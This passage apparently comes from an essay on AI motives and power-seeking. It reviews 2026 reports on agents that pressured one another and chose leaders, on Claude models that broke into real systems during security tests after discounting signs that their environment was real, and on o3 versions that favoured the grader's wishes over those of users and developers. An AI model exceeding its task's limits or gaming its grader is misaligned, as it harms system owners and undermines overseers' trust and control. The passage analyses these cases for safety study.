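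Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the agents of that summer pressured one another, chose leaders and sometimes sacrificed themselves for the group. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued in a book of the same name that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they have a position to defend. Choosing leaders could be a sign of status seeking copied from people, or just a practical way to organise hundreds of agents. The self-sacrifice is harder to explain by a survival instinct, but it makes sense if staying in operation mattered to the agents only when it helped with the task.

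*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Their task was to break in, so these cases show neither a wish to dominate nor a decision to seek power as a means to something else. They do show that a machine can cause the same kind of damage as one that seeks power if it is careless about the limits of its task.

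In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, directly tested how training by reward affects a model's motives. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that the grader of its work wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

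A model that tries to please its grader is deferring to a judge, which is almost the opposite of dominance. But no developer intended o3 to have this motive, and the motive grew stronger with training. It would also give a model a reason to seek power wherever controlling the grader was easier than satisfying it.
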